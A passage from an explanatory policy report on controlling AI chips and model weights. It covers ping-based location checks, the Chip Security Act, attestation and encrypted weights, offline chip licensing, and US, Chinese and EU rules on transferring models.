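The limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond also assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 150 kilometres instead. The fastest possible answer from Shenzhen to Singapore would then take about 17 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond answer would still rule Shenzhen out. A verifier who assumes typical internet delays can draw smaller circles but loses this certainty, since some connections are faster than usual. IAPS warns that technically advanced opponents could still manipulate the results, but it expects the method to deter most smugglers.

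### Chips that are still in their boxes

A chip cannot respond to a ping until someone installs it and connects it to a network, but smugglers often divert chips earlier, during shipping or storage. In the IAPS guide *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) lists this as the main limitation of timing checks and suggests inspections or video when something looks wrong.

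In his testimony, Huang gave the example of Nvidia's investigation into its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data centre, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's checks. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

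With a register of serial numbers, a regulator could identify the chips that have not answered. If a data centre has bought 1,000 chips and the server receives signed answers from 800, the regulator can list the 200 that are unaccounted for. This kind of reconciliation works for chips but not for copies of a model. The regulator would still need a visit to learn whether the 200 are in a storeroom or in China. The register would also need a deadline for installing new chips, because otherwise a smuggler could keep claiming that they were still in their boxes.

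IAPS suggests combining timing checks with a central register, which would make it much harder to fake the location of many chips at once. The register could resemble the tobacco databases that record each pack's serial number. Unlike a cigarette pack, a chip can respond to location checks every day for years after it is sold.

### Ten million simulated scenarios

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (CSET, October 2026), is the most systematic comparison of ways to check a chip's location. It covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning such as GPS, timing signals, and methods that infer a location from the networks a chip connects to.

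They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

GPS can give a position to within about three metres, but IAPS reports that someone can fake a GPS signal with equipment costing about $200. GPS signals also have trouble reaching the inside of a data centre. Location checks based on timing are thousands of times less precise but harder to fake. Avellar notes that a company could fake video evidence by staging the scene or generating the footage with AI.

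The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection in every scenario.

IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that a network for verifying chip locations would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the chips were spread over 1,000 sites, that would be roughly $2,500 to $12,500 per site. Sending inspectors to a foreign data centre could easily cost as much for a single visit, whereas the servers could check the site every day. For comparison, $12.5 million is the price of about 340 chips. IAPS's paper gives a much lower figure for a basic software system, less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several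 years. The higher estimate may describe a larger network with a server near every major data centre.

All ten million scenarios came from the same model, though, rather than from observations, so any factor the model left out would be missing from every one. The result also concerns value for money, not the total number of chips found. Inspectors can open boxes, and they may be worth paying for even if each chip they find costs more.

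Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based verification has serious limitations. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he calls the number of smugglers the extra expense would deter "unknowable". He does not expect any system to stop smuggling completely, and he recommends supplementing verification with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. CSET advises BIS to start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

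### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that anyone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Companies would have 180 days to comply after the bill became law.

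The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the approved site. The bill therefore allows ping-based verification but does not require it.

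Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, reads this version as letting the Commerce Department choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as leaving the choice to companies. If companies choose, one that prefers not to find missing chips could pick a weak audit. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since a site that knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. She would require random or very short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make.

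The bill is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include it with two other measures aimed at China, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators were still working on the final text in late November.

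Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. It was the first time he had signalled his support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had bipartisan support but was not yet law.

### The industry in public and in private

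In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, far longer than the original 180-day deadline.

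Supporters reply that the chips need no redesign. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, its processors already contain the key needed to prove their identity. Developers have also demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips using ordinary cloud servers. IAPS estimates that a full system could be ready in as little as six months. The demonstrations weaken the claim that the method may be impossible, but they do not show how reliable it would be across hundreds of thousands of chips.

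Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia has privately agreed with its supporters on this point. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with the company's representatives, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a single source with a stake in the bill, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

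Nvidia's later actions make location checking more believable, since the company evidently considers some form of it feasible. On 30 November Nvidia said, without giving a starting date, that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses data from servers and signal delays to assess whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

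IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the software will verify the identity and location of products for BIS audits. But Nvidia earns money from chips wherever they end up, so it has less reason than a regulator to look hard for missing ones. The tobacco protocol keeps cigarette companies from running their own tracking systems for the same reason. The 100,000 chips are also less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

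Other objections concern trust. Nvidia opposes what it calls backdoors and kill switches, hidden ways to access a chip or turn it off. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its products, and customers elsewhere may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they believe Washington can monitor their computers. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) calls the bill an "attack surface", a new opening for hackers, and says that moving it through the defence bill is inhibiting debate.

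Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. This does not stop a company from adding one voluntarily. Still, timing a signal does not require a kill switch or reveal the data a chip is processing. The worry about later uses has some basis, because IAPS suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow down chips in restricted places. A law that confined the collected data to export enforcement would address more of this concern than assurances about today's software would.

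The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that verification would help American exporters. Without it, BIS has to choose between restricting sales to whole countries and allowing exports that smugglers can divert. If buyers could show where their chips were, BIS could approve more sales. The benefit depends on how BIS would use the information, since the bill alone does not guarantee more export licences.

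The US government has also reduced some of the need for smuggling by allowing sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that this helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government still wants to limit China's access. Demand for smuggled chips will probably continue as long as the newest chips remain banned and much better than those China can make.

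### The right place and the wrong user

A chip can pass every location check while being used by someone the export rules are meant to exclude. At Huang's hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A ping from a server in Singapore would correctly show that such a chip was there. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a main objection to the bill, since the same chip could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

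The problem exists even inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A location check could not show whether those owners have access to the chips.

This is a reason to check customers as well as locations, though smuggling still matters. Avellar recommends searching company records for hidden owners before a sale and comparing a buyer's stated plans with its actual business. Cloud companies could make similar checks if export rules covered remote access. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on such access, and Nvidia says it will apply them to servers worldwide.

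Closing the smuggling route could push more Chinese developers towards renting chips from cloud companies. The United States would have more control over rented chips than smuggled ones, because it can pressure a cloud company in Singapore to cut off a customer but cannot easily make someone in Shenzhen return a chip.

### Paying people who report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate Senate bill from Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would have BIS pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. Whistleblowers can report facts that pings cannot reveal. A warehouse employee may know that boxes are leaving for China before anyone has connected a chip, and an accountant may know who really owns a customer.

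Rewards can be much larger than the $100 Chicago offered for tips about untaxed cigarettes. With a 10 per cent share, a tip that led to a $10 million fine would earn $1 million. The payments would come from money BIS had collected, which matters because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar expects that even this would not fully cover its needs.

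The reward is a share of the fine, so it depends on someone paying the fine. If a shell company vanishes after one shipment, there is no money to share, and its employees would have little financial reason to report it. The reward should work better against established server manufacturers and distributors, which have assets to lose and many employees who might report them. Whistleblowers abroad would also risk losing their jobs or facing legal action in countries where American law cannot protect them.

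The two bills could reinforce each other. If two hundred chips sent no signal, investigators would know which warehouse to ask about, and an employee there might know whether the boxes were still on the shelves.

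## Attestation and licences enforced by the chip

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not which program it is running. Many AI chips can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about their identity and the software they have started. Model developers already use attestation to give customers encrypted weights that only an approved machine can unlock. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licences.

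### How a chip reports its software

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker puts a private key, a long secret number, into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The maker issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia fuses the private key into the silicon, where neither software nor the computer that houses the chip can access it, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

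When a machine starts, it measures the software it loads by computing a short code from the contents of each file. Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different code.

Suppose a developer wants to check a customer's server before trusting it with a model. The developer's computer sends the server a new random number, and the server's chip signs a reply containing that number and the measurements. The developer's computer uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with those of approved software. Without the random number, a dishonest customer could record a good reply, change the software and resend the old reply.

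An AI server also has an ordinary processor, which produces its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks the two reports together. The results for the AI chip include the versions of its driver and basic firmware and whether the measurements and random number match (Nvidia's *GPU Claims*).

A successful check shows that a genuine chip started approved software, but not who is using the model or why. It also cannot reveal a flaw in that software, because a flawed program still matches its approved measurement.

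Factory-installed keys can also replace some physical supervision. The German chipmaker Infineon calculated in 2020 that final programming and testing in isolated, secure rooms would turn a $2 chip into a $5 one. It chose instead to rely on a key in the chip that lets buyers confirm where the chip came from, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports.

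### What AI chips offer now

Nvidia introduced attestation for its Hopper chips, which include the H100, as part of a feature called confidential computing. Confidential computing encrypts data and model weights while the machine is using them, so the people running the machine cannot read them through its normal controls.

Large models need several chips working together, which the first version did not support. Nvidia's Blackwell generation extends the protection to up to eight linked chips. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia lists as available now, extends it to a whole rack of 72 AI chips. But checking dozens of chips, processors and switches as one system is still a challenge, according to the summary of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

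The protection slows models only slightly. When Nvidia ran a large Qwen model on eight-chip Blackwell hardware, turning on confidential computing reduced output by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the workload. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a loss of less than 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The system's security is harder for outsiders to judge. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the Hopper design from scattered sources because there were no public specifications. Customers therefore have to take the seller's word for part of the system.

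### Encrypted weights

A developer usually has to either keep a model's weights on its own servers, which means customers must send it their data, or give customers the weights and lose control of them. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* explains a third option, which is to supply the weights in encrypted form.

The developer encrypts the model file and sets the conditions for releasing the key, such as which software and hardware the customer must use. The customer can store the encrypted file anywhere. When the customer's server starts, it requests the key from a key service and sends an attestation. The service withholds the key if the attestation is old or shows unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature. If the attestation meets the conditions, the service sends the key over a secure channel, and the server decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The customer can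 then use the model without seeing the weights, and the developer does not see the customer's data.

Companies already sell models this way. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises, and Deepgram does the same for voice models in regulated industries.

Encryption lets a developer count the machines running a model, which is impossible with ordinary model files. A customer can make ten thousand copies of the encrypted file, but each machine still needs the key, and the service that releases the key can record every release. If the customer has paid for ten servers, the service can refuse an eleventh. The developer can then check the number of machines against the number of licences, much as the Stamp Office could compare a card maker's aces with the packs it sold.

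Withdrawing permission is slower because attestation, according to Nvidia, typically happens once, at start-up. A server that already has the key could therefore keep running the model until its next restart. A developer could avoid this by supplying software that repeats the check every day, but the server would then need a working connection to the key service.

The customer can still distil a rival model from the answers. The security of the weights also depends on the software that handles them and the people who run the key service. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable model-serving code and a compromised key administrator among the dangers that confidential computing does not remove.

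### When the attacker owns the machine

Published attacks have shown that someone with physical access to a server can sometimes make a compromised machine pass attestation. Nvidia says that confidential computing does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are unintended leaks of information from a working machine. *Crypto x AI* explains that engineers designed this kind of protection to resist hostile software. Cloud companies and chipmakers therefore offer it together, with the chip blocking hostile software and the cloud company securing the building.

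The arrangement is weaker when a developer sends encrypted weights to a customer's own premises, which is the use Nvidia is promoting. The customer guards the building and is also the party most likely to want a copy. A bank or hospital will probably not attack its own servers because it could be sued, but a front company that plans to disappear has much less to lose.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts opponents in a similar way, using categories from an earlier report. Some spend little and are very afraid of discovery, others spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and the most dangerous spend heavily and don't care if they are discovered. Controls on AI chips have to work against the user, whereas most chip security was built to protect the user from outsiders.

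One remedy is an enclosure that detects an intrusion and erases the chip's keys, on the same principle as the anti-evidence seals described earlier. Some commercial security devices already do this. But AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out without giving an intruder a way in. It also makes repairs harder and can raise false alarms. If each enclosure wrongly erased its keys once in ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose almost three chips a day.

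### Licences that run out

Encrypted weights protect one developer's model, whereas offline licensing would control the chip, whatever model it runs. The chip could do a set amount of work before it needed a new signed licence. "Offline" means the chip can check the licence itself, without a live connection to the regulator.

The main proposals date from 2024. That January, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published broad assessments of controls built into chips, both of which included this idea. The RAND report divided a licensing system into the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Later that year, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version that makers might be able to add to existing chips, in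 *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*.

Parts of offline licensing were already familiar. CNAS (2024) later noted that Apple uses hardware checks to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and that Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. In these cases the seller or owner of the equipment sets the rules, whereas offline licensing would give that power to a regulator.

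Petrie's sample licence allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. If the chip runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds

or about 6.4 days. A data centre with 1,000 chips in constant use would need almost 57,000 licences a year, so software would have to handle most of the requests.

Each licence contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number and the regulator's signature. The chip accepts it only if the signature is genuine, the identity number is its own and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. The owner therefore can't use one licence twice or share it among chips. Suppose smugglers take 200 chips, each with three unused licences. The chips will run for up to 19 days and then stop, even if nobody knows where they are.

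These licences work much like duty aces obtained in advance. A card maker with a stock of aces could keep selling for a while after the Stamp Office cut off the supply, and a chip owner could stockpile licences in the same way. Petrie suggests asking for signed proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more, much as excise officers counted a maker's remaining aces. A chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its current licence, just as a maker still owed a shilling for a lost ace.

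Unlike an ace, which could go into any of a maker's packs, a licence works on only one chip. Licences are also much harder to forge, as long as the regulator's private key stays secret. A thief who obtained that key could issue any number of perfect licences for almost nothing, so nearly all of the forger's expense would be F, the fixed cost of stealing the key. Petrie proposes raising F by requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough.

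The chip also has to record each licence it uses, in memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie thought that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one, it can run on 6.4-day licences for about 21 months. To cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, which would also give a thief more time before the licence expired.

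In 2024 Petrie estimated that chipmakers could introduce the system within a year through a firmware update, and that building a more secure version into new hardware would take two to four years. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. Congress has since focused on checking where chips are, and the Chip Security Act would not require licences of this kind.

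### More secure designs from 2025

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker only has to disable that check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which controls an essential operation and checks its own licences. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

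This version also makes it much harder to stockpile licences. Each time the chip is switched on, every block starts with no allowance and generates a new random number. Only a licence for that number will work, so licences saved from an earlier session are useless.

The design exists only on paper. New hardware usually takes years to develop, and a fault in the blocks could stop a lawful owner's chip from working. Thieves who copied the regulator's keys could unlock every chip that relied on them, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the keys, those chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

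*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a broader plan. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect all the data and instructions that enter or leave. The second processor could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, such as letting a model leave the enclosure only in an encrypted form that only other approved devices can read. A newly trained model would then never exist as an ordinary file outside approved devices.

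The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers changes ranging from new software to custom hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these guarantees is feasible but expect a highly secure one to take several years. The first systems might combine existing confidential computing with locks, seals and cameras. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing offline licensing in parallel, partly to reduce risks sooner.

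Even a perfect enclosure could not show what people do with the results. A model searching a computer system for weaknesses may perform the same calculation whether the user plans to fix or exploit them.

### Old chips, foreign chips and leaked weights

Makers have already sold large numbers of chips without these controls. Some could receive a firmware update, and Petrie suggested in 2024 that governments might require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips. Either measure might persuade a large cloud company, but someone with smuggled chips has good reason to refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

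How much older chips without these controls matter depends on what people use them for. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the controls, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after two and a half years. They would soon be too few to train the largest models, but they could still run stolen models as well as before.

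Countries that make their own chips can stay out of the licensing system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a country could also leave an agreement by making chips without the controls, and they propose that international monitors watch the factories. Without an agreement, licensing would apply mainly to American designs, giving foreign buyers another reason to switch suppliers.

Encryption can't recover weights that have already leaked unencrypted or that a developer has published. A licensing system might limit the number of chips available, but a licence for clock cycles does not depend on which model the chip runs. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular weights or approved tasks. A regulator would then have to approve every model, including each fine-tuned version, which would be far more intrusive than counting cycles. If the regulator instead banned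 only certain files, a modified copy of a banned model would no longer match the list.

### Privacy and the off-switch

Attestation reveals less than an inspection would, but it still creates records. Nvidia collects internet addresses and each chip's unique identity through its attestation service. Other companies also depend on that service. Intel, for example, can't complete its combined check of a server's processor and AI chips when Nvidia's service is unavailable.

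A licence request could reveal very little. Petrie's 2024 design requires only a list of chip identity numbers, which an owner could email, though a regulator might also ask about location and purpose. The 2025 design needs only about 10 kilobytes of random numbers from each chip, but the operators of a secret facility may worry that somebody could hide information in them.

O'Gara and colleagues compare such worries to the reaction against the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. Objections to the surveillance and to weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from being widely adopted. To avoid the same outcome, O'Gara and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to large systems of the most powerful chips and excluding gaming hardware.

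The fear of an off-switch is harder to answer, because offline licensing is an off-switch. The regulator can turn off a chip by not renewing its licences, without sending a signal, and could do this to a foreign company during a trade dispute as easily as to a smuggler. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location checks do not really give hackers a new opening, but that the power to shut down chips remotely might. The body in charge could also use that power on its own authority, even if the location data were inconsistent.

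Petrie and colleagues reply that devices which only verify claims would give governments no new power to coerce. But they also suggest that the second processor could block a chip unless its owner installs regular updates, perhaps every three months. A device with that feature would contain an off-switch even if its official purpose were only verification.

One proposal would reduce the danger of abuse by requiring several major countries to approve any rules. Sharing control makes it harder for one government to impose new restrictions, but it can also let a minority of countries block licences that need regular renewal. If six of nine countries had to sign each licence, no single country could cut off a rival's chips, but any four could by refusing to sign.

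## Licensing the holding and transfer of AI models

A government can also try to control AI models through law alone, by making it an offence to send a model file abroad without permission. The United States wrote such a rule in January 2025 but never enforced it, and China published a draft in October 2026. Most developers who release weights rely on private terms instead.

People use the word "licence" for three arrangements. An export licence is permission from a state, and a company that sends a controlled item abroad without one can be fined or prosecuted. An open-weight licence is a set of terms that a developer attaches to a download and usually has to enforce itself. An access rule is a condition set by whoever hosts the model, such as requiring users to log in and give their names before downloading. The host can refuse a download but cannot control the file afterwards.

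The laws described below apply when someone transfers or releases a model, and none of them requires a permit just to keep one on a computer. California, by contrast, licensed every shop that sold cigarettes.

### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the last days of the Biden administration and covered both AI chips and model weights. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the framework would have imposed the first export controls on weights.

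The rule applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* summarises it. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. If 30,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they reach the threshold in

10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or about 96 days. Only a company with a very large cluster could produce a controlled model.

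Published weights were exempt because American export law does not cover published technology. The National Law Review describes two further exemptions. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. A model built on open weights was exempt unless its further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of those used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

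The threshold could therefore rise without any decision by the government.

| Operations used to train a closed model | If the largest published model used 5 × 10²⁵ | If the largest published model used 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | Free | Free |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

This made sense because refusing to sell a model to a foreign company achieves little if the company can download a better one. But the number of operations measures how much computation went into training, not what the model can do. An inefficiently trained open model could have exempted a more capable closed one from licensing, and a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold by publishing a large enough model.

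### Who needed permission

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies in a list of approved countries receive controlled weights without a licence, unless their headquarters or parent company was outside those countries. Companies from the approved countries could also keep the weights in most other countries, but not in China or others under an American arms embargo. Other recipients generally needed a licence. For countries such as China, officials would have refused licences by default, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

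A company that took weights outside the approved countries had to store them in a guarded building, in windowless server rooms, on machines that held no other organisation's data. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights. If the weights could leak out within six months at the permitted rate, the connection had to be a narrow, closely reviewed service, such as one that only answers questions. A trillion-byte model file would take six months to leak out at about 63,000 bytes a second.

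The rule covered weights trained outside the United States if the data centre used controlled American chips, so a model trained in Singapore could need an American licence. In the rule, regulators also warned cloud companies that a foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines would probably want to transfer the weights to its home country.

The rule's biggest gap, a deliberate one, was that it did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer that might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign bank could have published it to the whole world without one. In practice few developers would have done this, since publishing a closed model means giving away the product, but the control still depended on the developer wanting to keep the file secret.

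Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Officials had orders not to enforce this licensing law for weights during those 18 months, so the episode provides no evidence of how well such a law would work.

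### American law in late 2026

The rescission was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers computing power rather than model files. Data centres now need a licence if they use advanced American chips to supply significant amounts of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Those already doing so must obtain one within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

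The change fits an argument Khawam (2026) made two months earlier in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres may be one such chokepoint, since they are easier to find than files.

Exporters of closed weights from the United States no longer face a rule written for weights, but general export law still restricts dealings with embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations. The penalties can be severe even when much of the trade is in software. Miller Chevalier describes how Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design software and hardware to a customer that turned out to be an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced combined penalties of $140 million. Such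 penalties, like the rewards for reporting chip smugglers, work best against established companies with money to lose.

Commerce can also restrict particular models. In June 2026 it barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city government agency.

### China's draft and the European Union's AI Act

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Starting immediately and until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign ownership. It must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected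 price.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin, says that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. An inspector who has the file can count its parameters. The American threshold, which was based on the number of training operations, was harder to check because that number appears only in the developer's records. But size is a poor measure of ability, since a smaller model can be better than a larger one.

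新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), on the Xinhua news site, gives the commerce ministry's answers to reporters about how the draft would treat different ways of selling a model. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export. A developer that ran the model on its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Selling access through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) would not count as exporting the model. Technology that is already public is excluded, and future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Those licences would give the ministry a list of releases, but not of the copies people then made.

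The European Union's AI Act regulates supply within the EU. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to models with public weights and a free, open-source licence, unless the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the former American threshold. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, that from that month the European Commission could restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

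| | Sending closed weights to a foreign customer | Publishing weights | Selling access online |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | General export law only | Outside export control | Generally allowed, but Commerce barred foreign use of two models |
| European Union | No permit required by the AI Act | Provider's duties, reduced for most open-source models | Provider's full duties |
| China | Registration for listed technology; a licence under the draft if the model is restricted | Automatic licence under the draft | Not a model export under the draft |

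All three laws treat publication at least as leniently as a private sale, even though publication is the only kind of transfer that nobody can reverse. Governments are lenient because they value open research and because published models can win a developer users around the world. As a result, these laws give a state very little control over how open-weight models spread.

### Terms attached to a download

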